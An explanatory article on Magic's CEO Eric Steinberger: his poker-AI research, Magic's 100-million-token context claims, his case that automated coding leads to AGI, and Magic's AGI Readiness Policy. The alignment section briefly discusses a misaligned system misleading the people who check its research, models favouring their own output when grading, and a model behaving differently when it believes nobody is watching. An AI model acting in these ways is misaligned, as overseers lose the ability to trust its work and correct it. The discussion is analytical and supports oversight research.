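# Eric Steinberger on reaching AGI through automated coding, and Magic's AGI Readiness Policy

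## What Steinberger has built: poker algorithms and long-context models

Eric Steinberger is a Vienna-born AI researcher and the chief executive of Magic, a small San Francisco company he founded in 2022 with Sebastian De Ro. Magic wants to automate software engineering and use that to automate the research that produces better AI. Steinberger believes this is a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In 2024 the company also published an AGI Readiness Policy, a set of safety commitments in case its own models become dangerous. What Steinberger and Magic have built partly determines how seriously to take the argument and the policy. Their work consists of some published research on poker and a series of language models that Magic has described in blog posts but, on the public evidence, never released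 for general use.

Most of this account of Steinberger's early career comes from his own telling in *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a podcast interview by Sequoia Capital, which had invested in Magic. He settled on AI at 14, before he could program. While still at school, he sent Johannes Heinrich, a researcher at DeepMind, an email many pages long with ten ideas for beating an algorithm from Heinrich's doctorate. Heinrich then criticised his work every two weeks for about a year. Noam Brown, a leading researcher on poker AI at Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta), noticed the resulting paper, and Steinberger worked there part-time while studying computer science at Cambridge. He also started ClimateScience, a nonprofit with about 1,000 volunteers. Doing all three proved too much, so he dropped out of university. He stopped running the nonprofit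 when he decided that AGI was closer than the 20 years he had assumed.

### Regret, and three poker papers

Poker is hard for computers because the players cannot see each other's cards. Someone who always bets strong hands and folds weak ones reveals which they hold, so good play has to mix its actions at random in the right proportions. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Researchers measure how far a program falls short of it by its exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent would win from it.

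The standard method for getting there is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A program plays against itself over many rounds and keeps a running tally of regret for every action in every situation. The regret of an action is how much more the player would have won, on average, by always taking that action in that situation instead of following the current strategy. CFR weights this by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play lead there at all. In symbols, for player *i*, action *a* and a situation *I* (everything the player can observe at that moment), the regret on round *t* is

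$$r^t(I,a) = \pi_{-i}(I)\,\big(v(I,a) - v(I)\big)$$

where $v(I,a)$ is the expected winnings from taking *a*, $v(I)$ the expected winnings from the current strategy, and $\pi_{-i}(I)$ the weight. The program adds these up over the rounds and picks its next strategy by regret matching: it ignores negative totals and plays the other actions in proportion to their regret. Suppose the totals for raising, calling and folding stand at 3, 1 and −2. The positive regrets sum to 4, so the program raises with probability 0.75, calls with probability 0.25 and never folds. Folding may return later, since its tally keeps changing. The strategy of any single round can go on swinging back and forth indefinitely; it is the average over all rounds that converges to an equilibrium.

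Classical CFR needs a table with an entry for every situation, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>160</sup> states. Programmers made the table smaller by grouping similar situations, which takes expert knowledge and loses detail. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) replaced the table with a neural network. On each round, their program, Deep CFR, plays through a sample of the game, trying every action at one player's decisions but only one action at each of the opponent's decisions and one outcome for each deal. It stores the resulting regrets and trains a "value network" to predict them, including for situations it hasn't sampled. At the end, a second network is trained to imitate the average strategy. In limit hold'em, Deep CFR beat Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), an earlier method by Heinrich and David Silver, by 43 thousandths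 of a big blind per hand. It lost by 11 thousandths to a program using the most detailed hand-made abstraction.

Steinberger's *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) removed the second network. It keeps the value network from every training round on disk, draws one at random at the start of each hand, favouring later rounds, and plays the whole hand with it. This reproduces the average strategy, in which a saved strategy counts for more at decisions it reaches more often. For example, if two saved strategies are equally likely to be drawn, and one calls the first bet 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average at the next decision must weight the first nine times as heavily because it gets there nine times as often. Using one strategy for the whole hand produces exactly this weighting without further calculation, and avoids the errors a second network would add.

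Steinberger had both methods share the same value networks, so that only the averaging differed, and played them against each other in a large hold'em variant. His version clearly won in evaluations of three million hands each. The two strategies nearly agreed at the first decision and diverged more with each further action, as one would expect if the second network's errors were to blame. The gap between the methods was smaller in an enlarged version of Leduc, a toy poker game with a tiny deck. Steinberger's method was a neat simplification of someone else's algorithm, and he has never presented it as much more. He told Sequoia Capital that Brown would probably have thought of it the next day. Brown and his co-authors mention it as an option in the final version of their paper.

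Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) took a more substantial step a year later with *DREAM*, an algorithm designed to learn from ordinary play, with one action per decision and no going back. Deep CFR and its variant both need a perfect simulator, a program that can return to the same position with the same hidden cards and try each action in turn. Nobody can do that in a real negotiation. But learning from ordinary play makes the estimates noisy. If the program tries an action only one time in ten, it has to multiply each result by ten to make up for the nine times it didn't try it. An action worth 10 chips is then estimated at 100 once and at zero the other nine times, so the estimate is right on average but varies widely.

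DREAM's remedy is a baseline, a learned guess *b* at what each action is worth. For an action that the program takes with probability *p* and that yields *v*, the estimate becomes

$$b + \frac{v - b}{p}$$

and for actions it did not take, the estimate is simply *b*. With a guess of 9 in the example above, the estimates are 19 once and 9 on the other nine occasions. The average is still 10, and the spread is a tenth of what it was. A bad guess does not bias the result; it only leaves more noise in.

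In Leduc, DREAM needed about a hundredth as many samples as NFSP, and it matched Steinberger's earlier method without using a simulator. Without the baseline, the same approach did badly. Although DREAM needs no simulator, its baseline network takes both players' private cards as input during training. The worst-case bound that Steinberger and colleagues proved also grows exponentially with the number of decisions a player makes in a game, so the guarantee is loose for long games. Steinberger also released the software behind his early experiments as *PokerRL* (2019), an open-source framework, with contributions from De Ro, that runs poker-learning algorithms on one machine or a cluster and measures how exploitable they are.

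None of this concerned language models. The connection is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes of its own actions and had worked for years in narrow domains such as games. Steinberger told Sequoia Capital that his plan was to take large language models, make them very efficient, give them a giant context and apply RL to the whole. He thinks the last big problem is probably getting models to make productive use of far more computation when they answer. So far, Magic has mostly shown the giant context in public.

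### Five million tokens, then a hundred million

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. A very large window would be useful for a programmer's assistant because it could hold all of a company's code, including private code that was never in the training data, along with its documentation and the libraries it uses.

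Magic's first model of this kind, LTM-1 (for "long-term memory"), had a 5-million-token context window. The model directory LLM Reference dates the announcement to 6 June 2023 and says Magic used the model in an early-access coding product but offered no public interface. Kanaries' *Longterm Memory ChatGPT?*, an explainer from the time, describes LTM-1 as a prototype and puts 5 million tokens at about 500,000 lines of code, or 5,000 files.

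The larger claim came on 29 August 2024. In Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), the company announced LTM-2-mini, with a window of 100 million tokens: roughly 10 million lines of code, or 750 novels. To show why this was difficult, Magic worked out what the same window would demand of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at that time. Models like Llama rely on attention, in which each new token is compared with every earlier one, and to avoid recomputing everything they store two lists of numbers per token, a "key" and a "value". Llama has 126 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 groups of attention heads, at 128 numbers per group and 2 bytes per number:

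$$126 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 516{,}096 \text{ bytes per token}$$

That is half a megabyte for roughly every word, or about 51 terabytes for 100 million tokens. An H100, the Nvidia chip on which much of the industry then ran, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single user would need 638 of them to store the context. Magic says LTM-2-mini needs a small fraction of one H100's memory. The arithmetic for Llama is sound, but no one would try to run it with a context that long. Meta built the model for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and the memory needed to store that many fits on one chip.

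Magic also claimed that, for each token of output at this length, its mechanism needed roughly 1,000 times less computation than Llama's attention. A footnote restricts the claim to attention and excludes the parts of a model whose computation per token doesn't depend on context length. By Magic's own formula, Llama's attention at 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per token, and the rest of the model, at the usual two operations per parameter, takes about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup>. If attention took a thousandth as many operations, the rest of the model would account for most of the computation, and a model of Llama's size would need something like 340 times less computation overall. At 100,000 tokens, attention is only a third of the total, so improving it could reduce the total by at most a third.

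Some of the gain may come from LTM-2-mini being, as its name suggests, a small model, since attention takes less computation in small models. By the same formula, attention in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Meta's family, takes about a sixteenth as much computation as in the 405B version. Magic expected its largest LTM-2 model to keep a 500-fold advantage, so size probably does not explain most of the gain. But the company has not published the mechanism or the number of parameters, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the mechanism from that of size.

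### The HashHop test

Efficient memory is of little use if the model cannot find things in it. The popular test for this was the "needle in a haystack", in which a model must retrieve an odd sentence hidden in a very long text. Magic objected that the sentence stands out, as a remark about two people having coffee would in a novel about whales, so a model can discard nearly everything else and still pass. Steinberger told Sequoia Capital that it was like walking through the text with a little backpack and picking up the one weird thing.

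HashHop, a test that Magic designed and released as open source, removes the oddity by making all of the text equally meaningless. The context consists of pairs of random letter strings ("hashes") in shuffled order, with the first string in each pair pointing to the second. The model receives one string and must follow the chain from it for up to six hops. It has to retain every pair, because random strings have no pattern to compress and nothing in the text indicates which pair the question will be about. The hops imitate real code, where a variable in one file may refer to a function that another file imports from a third. The model writes out every intermediate string in the easier version but must give the final string directly in the harder one.

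Magic reported the following recall:

| Context length | One to six hops, steps written out | Two hops, no steps written out |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 32 million tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 50 million tokens | 95% | 95% |
| 100 million tokens | 85–95% | 80% |

Performance got worse with three or more hops and no intermediate steps, though Magic gave no figures for this. The results are impressive for the context length, but they come from models that Magic had trained on hashes. They show that the architecture can store and look up a very large number of arbitrary associations after training on that task. Recall of random strings doesn't establish whether a model trained on code could use 10 million lines of it to write a good program.

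Magic had trained a prototype, several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, to produce code changes, but wrote that "its code synthesis abilities were not good enough yet". Magic reported that the prototype built a calculator with a custom interface framework that appeared only in its context, and that it added a password-strength meter to Documenso, an open-source project, without human help. Magic conceded that the instructions for the meter were more specific than one would expect in practice, and that such meters are common in web applications.

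### Money, machines and the record since 2024

In the same announcement, Magic said it had raised $515 million in total, including $320 million in a recent investment from Eric Schmidt, Jane Street, Sequoia, Atlassian and others. (The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing* gave the total as $465 million.) The company had 23 staff and 8,000 H100s, and was already training a large LTM-2 model. It was planning two supercomputers with Google Cloud, Magic-G4 on H100s and Magic-G5 on Nvidia's newer GB200 system, and meant to scale up to tens of thousands of the newer chips over time. Magic used HashHop in its fundraising, and Sonya Huang, who conducted the podcast interview, said that Magic's results on it led Sequoia to invest.

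There is no public evidence that Magic ever released the large LTM-2 model or a generally available product, or that it published a technical paper on its method. Because of this silence, *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026), a community article posted in January 2026 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried to reconstruct the method. It starts from the fact that ordinary models split a random string into several tokens, which turns a simple lookup into a messy matching problem. If each string is a single token instead, attention works like a dictionary. A solver built this way, in about 300 lines of Python, scored 100% on HashHop at up to 10 million tokens, while the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had fallen to 4% by 1 million.

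The article then applies the idea to code, with function names as the single tokens. A model with 165 million parameters retrieved the right function every time from a collection of 2,000. With 20,000 functions, it retrieved the right one 70% of the time when given the exact name and 67% when given a description. Combined with a small code-writing model, it produced a working calculator in an unfamiliar framework and a password meter. These were much like Magic's demonstrations, although the password meter ran in a mock application instead of Documenso.

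The solver cannot read code or anything else, so a system can score perfectly on HashHop without having any useful ability. One commenter on the article pointed out that a plain text search would probably solve HashHop too. Magic's models may still do something much more general, and *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* concedes that nobody outside the company can know whether the two methods are alike. The fall in accuracy with 20,000 functions is a weakness of the copy, so it does not count against Magic.

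Meanwhile, other developers had extended their context windows, though not nearly as far. In March 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had made a window of 1 million tokens generally available for two of its Claude models, at no extra charge for long inputs. That is a hundredth of what Magic claimed for LTM-2-mini, but customers could use it. The reconstruction's author suggested in a comment that long context had come to matter less because models can now reason and use tools. A model that can search a codebase for the files it needs has less need to hold all of them in context at once. This is a reasonable guess about why Magic has been silent.

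Magic resurfaced on 8 September 2026 with a result on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reported that the company's recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. The recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, "meaningfully outperformed" every open base model on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

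For a company that admits it does not have 100,000 chips, this may be a more useful achievement than the long context was, because it directly affects whether a small firm can compete at all. However, the comparison covers only open models, and the leading American companies do not publish how they train theirs. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts text, while Magic set out to build one that can complete software projects. A base model with good perplexity still needs a good deal of further training to do that, and Magic has yet to show the public a model that does.

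## Why he thinks automating software engineering leads to AGI

Steinberger made his case for coding most fully in a Sequoia Capital interview released in September 2024, though mostly recorded earlier. He starts from Magic's own staff, who write software, specifically AI models. An AI that could do their jobs could continue the company's work of building AGI without them. Ultimately he wants to talk to his computer, go to lunch and come back to find that it has built AGI.

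His argument has five steps:

1. Building better AI is mostly a matter of writing software.
2. A model that is a great software engineer could therefore do the job of everyone at Magic.
3. Great researchers are scarce, but a company can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for.
4. Such a model could therefore improve both AI systems and their alignment (making them pursue what their developers and users intend) without waiting for more people.
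5. Repeated improvement of this kind leads to AGI, and AGI can do the rest.

His argument assumes that building AI is mostly writing software, though he never says so. A great software engineer can do everyone's job at Magic only if no job there requires other skills.

Steinberger calls the automated software engineer the "minimum viable AGI" "because then it creates everything else". The phrase adapts "minimum viable product", the startup term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Magic builds only an automated software engineer for the same reason. Steinberger thought Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was fantastic, but that anyone who expects models to write their own code soon would not be interested in it as a step toward AGI.

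Poolside, which also trains coding models as a way to AGI, chose code for a different reason. Its founders, Jason Warner and Eiso Kant, explained the choice to Bronsdon (2025) in *First Code, Then AGI*. Kant called code a "proxy task for intelligence" because writing it takes both broad knowledge of the world and long chains of reasoning. Poolside therefore sees code as good training for a model. Steinberger makes the more ambitious claim that the finished coding model will do the remaining research itself.

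### The recipe

Language models can deal with almost any subject but reason unreliably. Steinberger planned to apply RL to them because RL systems had reasoned very well, though only within narrow domains. Programs for games such as poker and Go had long played far better when they could search before each move, and he expected search to help language models in the same way.

He said the missing capability was "general domain long horizon reliability", the ability to finish long tasks of any kind without going wrong. Small error rates add up quickly. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the task only 37% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

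His remedy is inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. A standard language model uses about the same amount of compute for each token, whether that token is a comma or a choice the whole program depends on. Steinberger wants to find productive ways to use up to a million times more compute on the tokens that matter. His reasons are also financial, as he would rather spend $1 billion on pretraining and a little more on inference than $10 billion on pretraining.

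The crudest way to use more computation on a problem is "best of N", in which the model makes many attempts and keeps the best one. If it solves a problem one time in ten, 44 independent attempts will include a correct answer 99% of the time. Someone or something still has to recognise that answer. Programmers can often do this by running tests, so the method suits code well.

Steinberger was right about this, and fairly early. He said in the interview that there was no successful public recipe for combining language models with RL. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering, and the other leading developers soon followed. But Poolside's founders had already made the same bet in 2023. They told Bronsdon that many people at the time thought they were "kind of crazy".

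### Coding agents doing AI research

The best test of his main argument is the experience of companies whose coding agents now work on AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale or deploy a system.

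OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gave more detailed figures. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Magic's staff do exactly this kind of software engineering, so even the coding step in the argument is still incomplete.

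Doing more tasks does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that they also had much more computing power by then, which makes it hard to tell how much the agents contributed. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

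The strongest evidence for Steinberger's view comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate and reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace by about 70%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

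The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Even so, Steinberger predicted a company whose AI substantially speeds up its own research, and METR took that possibility seriously enough to examine the risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

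How much further this can go depends on the work that is not coding. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of a researcher's time, AI makes it *s* times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

If coding is half the job, making it four times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.6, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses the case of instant coding in an essay on Anthropic's rising code output. In that case, useful code output could at most double too. A much larger rise would mean that some of the code is of little use, or that researchers have found ways to substitute easily produced code for other work, for example by trying ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the essay's model.

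AI is not yet good enough at that other work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's newest model scored 82%, but none of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Even an excellent programmer could have all of these failures of judgement.

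The best model at coding can also differ from the best model at other work. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's model came first overall with 166 points but trailed Anthropic's by 164 to 167 on software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found its successor best across a range of valuable professional work but bad at software engineering. The gaps on Epoch's index are small, and a model can be very good at coding without being the best. Still, these results count against assuming that a model that is a great software engineer could do everyone else's job at an AI company.

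### When people stop reviewing

Steinberger wanted Magic to feel like a colleague. He divides AI products into useless ones, assistants the user has to micromanage, and systems so competent that the user only has to say what they want and answer questions. The notes for the 2024 No Priors podcast episode *Building toward a bright post-AGI future with Eric Steinberger from Magic.dev* also describe a product "more like a colleague than a tool".

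Steinberger draws the line at whether a person has to review the code. When Sonya Huang, the interviewer, mentioned an agent that solved 14% of the problems on a popular software benchmark, he replied that even 96% would not be enough for him to trust it. He wanted "99-point something", or slightly more than his own developers achieve. He had made a similar point a year earlier in This Week in Startups' *Magic.dev CEO Eric Steinberger on making developers bionic* (2023), where he compared the final step to the last 10% of developing self-driving cars.

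Common measures of progress use a much lower bar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of task that AI agents complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR, which runs these measurements, also reads the same curve at 80% success, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* observes that this second figure is always much shorter. The curve has the form

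$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the length at which the chance is 50%, and *β* sets how steeply it falls. Suppose the 80% length is a fifth of the 50% length. Then *β* is about 0.86, and the 99% length is about a two-hundredth of *h*. A model that succeeds half the time at ten-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. Nobody should take an extrapolation so far along the curve literally, but it shows how distant Steinberger's standard can be from an impressive headline.

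Companies still check AI-written code. Nolan (2026), in *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges*, reports that AI tools produce more code than firms' testing systems can handle. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, raised $143 million in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *CodeRabbit bags $143M to help companies get a grip* (2026). Some of this checking may never go away, and it may not need to, since even in Steinberger's description of working with his best engineer, someone else still reviews the code.

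### Owning the model

Magic trained its own models at great expense because Steinberger thought a company that rents one has no future. If a customer builds a $100 billion business on a supplier's model, he argued, the supplier will build the same business itself. It can double the price of access, then undercut the customer with a rival product. Huang objected that cloud providers had not done this to the companies they host. Steinberger answered that Netflix and Uber are much harder to copy than a chat window. He therefore expected the value to be with the makers of AGI and of hardware, "never at the application level".

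The model makers' growth supports him. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. But "never" was too strong. Blacksmith reached its $1 billion valuation, which had nearly doubled in two months, without building models. Customers need more of what it sells as coding models improve, so the model makers threaten it less than they would a rival coding agent.

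Steinberger also left out a middle course, which is to build on another company's open-weight model. AIAIAI.FYI's *Developer tools* reports that Cognition, which makes coding agents, trained its SWE-2.1 model by applying RL to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that has downloaded the weights doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise the price of access. It gets much of the independence Steinberger wanted without paying for pretraining, although it relies on others to keep publishing good models.

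### What AGI costs, and when

Steinberger argued that Magic could compete with much richer companies if it had the right ideas and could raise enough money to build AGI. A rival with a hundred times the hardware, he thought, would not get there much sooner. He expected AGI to cost a very large sum but "not $100 billion", and readily admitted that if he was wrong, Magic would not have the money.

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026, as reported by Fortune, disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of that capacity will serve customers, so the spending is weaker evidence against Steinberger's view than it seems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations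 to train, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, they would cost about $140 million. The 8,000 H100s that Magic had in 2024 could perform them in roughly a year. A company that has raised half a billion dollars can therefore afford one frontier training run.

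Steinberger's estimate assumes a company that already has the right ideas. Companies find those ideas partly by running large numbers of experiments, most of which fail, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So Steinberger was probably right about the cost of the final run, but the research leading up to it could cost many times more.

The agents themselves are affordable. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, agents for Magic's entire 2024 staff of 23 would cost about $14 million over 250 working days.

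Steinberger said it would take a "very small number of years", and "way less" than ten, before people could give a computer a goal and come back to finished work. He joked that Huang should multiply his timelines by one and a half or two. More than two years later, no one has such a system. If OpenAI meets its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, less than four years after the interview, his forecast will have held up well.

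### Jobs and life afterwards

Steinberger expects AI to replace much human work and thinks most people in the industry know this but dislike saying so. He is relaxed about it. He said that nearly everyone used to farm and that people now prefer not to. In his view, if an economy produces as much or more with fewer inputs, people only have to work out how to distribute the results.

One weakness of the comparison with farming is that people left the land over generations. Steinberger expects the change in a few years, so he cannot rely on children choosing different careers from their parents. Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore* interviewed Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companies Replika and Wabi, who has stopped hiring junior engineers, partly because of AI. In the same article, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution warns of a long and "politically explosive"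 period of job losses among some of the best-paid workers. One founder's hiring proves little about the economy, but distribution is the hard part of the problem, and Steinberger offers no proposal for it.

His description of society after AGI is hopeful and equally general. He told This Week in Startups that AI would transform medicine, energy and logistics and give people ingenuity they could not previously have imagined.

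### Automating alignment research

Steinberger argues that automating software engineering could make AI safer as well as more capable. He said that if he had Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the architecture behind modern language models, on his computer, he could run a million copies and "maybe alignment would just be solved". He admitted that he was simplifying a great deal and offered to talk about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, but the conversation moved on. Magic likewise says on its careers page that automated research could "solve alignment more reliably than humans can alone". Neither Steinberger nor Magic explains which problems the copies would work on or how anyone would know that they had solved them.

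That last omission is serious because people have to decide whether to trust alignment research, and they may be unable to tell a sound result from a merely persuasive one when a more capable system produced it. If the system is misaligned, it may even have a reason to mislead them. A million copies make this harder because they produce far more work to check and share the same faults. People can't simply leave the grading to AI either, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence that AI accelerates research comes from tasks with clear answers, which alignment often lacks.

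OpenAI gives the best reply: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." If companies are going to automate capabilities work anyway, alignment will fall behind unless they automate it too. Some alignment work can also be checked. For instance, researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see whether a new method finds it. Alignment is also one of the eleven fields in GDPx, the benchmark that Kan and colleagues used, so at least some alignment work can be set as tasks that people know how to grade.

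This answers part of the objection. Automated researchers could produce better tools for finding faults, which people could use to check later work. But no planted fault can show how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity to do harm and believes nobody is watching. OpenAI itself wrote that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing. More researchers, human or artificial, would help with alignment, but Steinberger has given no reason to think a shortage of them is the main obstacle.

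### The route and the company

Steinberger chose a good route to AGI. The leading companies now use coding agents to speed up their own research, and they built those agents with roughly the ingredients he named. His main mistake was to assume that research judgement comes with programming skill.

His reasoning is weaker on whether Magic was well placed to take that route. He expected several companies to reach AGI at about the same time, raise money on the strength of it and then compete on fairly even terms. METR's findings suggest that a company with better models gains an advantage well before AGI. It can already do faster research, which leads to still better models, and it can use them internally before anyone else can buy them. As Todd notes, more revenue also pays for more compute.

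Magic has little of this. It has no widely used product to bring in revenue and has published no evidence that its models speed up its own work. Its small size matters less than it once did, since agents can do some of the work of a larger staff, and its pretraining result suggests that it can still find efficiencies on a modest budget. But the best agents available to it belong to its competitors, and Magic may have to rent them to keep up, even though Steinberger said no serious AI company should depend on those suppliers.

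## What Magic's AGI Readiness Policy commits the company to

Magic was early to write down what it would do if its own models became dangerous. Its AGI Readiness Policy is a frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Magic published it in the summer of 2024. The policy cites a test score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June, and by August the policy appeared in a footnote to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At that time METR counted only three companies with detailed policies of this kind: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

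No international pledge required Magic to do this. The UK government announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, but Magic was not one of them. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that Magic had since joined, along with Nvidia and two Chinese developers. The commitments are voluntary, and they include not developing or deploying a model at all if the company cannot keep the risks below the thresholds it has set.

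This account of the policy's wording relies mostly on long excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 edition) and quotations in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

### From a coding score to a halt

The policy at first requires Magic only to measure how well its models write code. Once they are good enough at that, Magic has to test them for dangerous abilities. METR has published a framework with a similar design for developers behind the frontier. The reasoning is that tests for dangerous abilities take time and expert help, while a model weaker than those already in public use adds little risk.

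The first stage leads to the second as follows:

1. At the end of a training run, Magic's engineers test the model on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of problems from competitive programming websites. They also use private tests of software engineering.
2. A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench sets off the second stage. So does reaching the thresholds on the private tests, which Magic has not described.
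3. Magic must then add a full set of dangerous capability evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy. It must do so before "substantial further model development" or any public release of such models.
4. If adequate evaluations are not ready when a model passes the trigger, Magic "will halt further model development" until they are.

Separately, before Magic releases a model that beats the best coding models of the day, it must evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities and have sufficient protections in place. The threshold for this rule rises as coding models improve, unlike the 50% trigger, which is fixed.

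### What a score of 50% means

Magic chose the 50% trigger by looking at the best public models, all of which scored below it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 48.8% of problems on its first attempt, three versions of GPT-4 solved 39–44%, and a DeepSeek coding model solved 38.1%.

The margin was too small to mean much. Magic's list counts only problems from after each model's training data ended, so that the model could not have seen the answers. That is a sensible precaution, but it left Claude with only two months of problems. If a model has a true success rate *p* and the test has *n* problems, the standard error of its score is

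$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 problems and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. It would take about 1,700 problems to reduce it to 1.2 points, the gap between Claude's score and the trigger. A model near the trigger could therefore score above or below it by chance, and Magic would be wise to treat a score in the high forties as a warning.

A model's score on first attempts also understates what it can do with more computation. A model that solves 40% of problems on the first try might solve well over half if it could keep the best of ten attempts. METR does not list Magic among the companies that commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing.

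Frontier models have improved a lot since 2024. Agents can now finish some research tasks that would take a person hours, so a score of 50% on short programming puzzles no longer identifies a leading model. This makes the trigger stricter relative to the frontier, since Magic would have to do its full safety work even for a model much weaker than ones its customers can already buy.

The policy allows Magic to raise the threshold, or change the tests, if public evidence emerges that models beyond the threshold can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The Board of Directors must approve the change, with input from outside security and safety advisers. A rival's release of a stronger model would not be enough by itself to justify a change, because a model can be widely available and still dangerous.

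A fixed threshold also gives only one warning. Scores of 55% and 95% both exceed it, and because Magic checks at the end of a training run, a single large run could take a model from well below the threshold to far above it. Magic seems to have recognized this problem, since it says the expanded policy will set further thresholds that apply during training as well as before release.

### The four threat models

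Magic names four threat models, meaning ways its models could help cause a catastrophe, and gives a critical threshold for each. It calls the thresholds "illustrative" and says it may add threat models as it learns more.

The cyberoffense threshold is the most detailed, with three examples of what would meet it. The model could cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, either for finding new zero-days (flaws unknown to the program's maker) or for breaking critical infrastructure. It could gain access to previously inaccessible classified information from a major government. Or it could give a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure within three months, using $1 million of computing.

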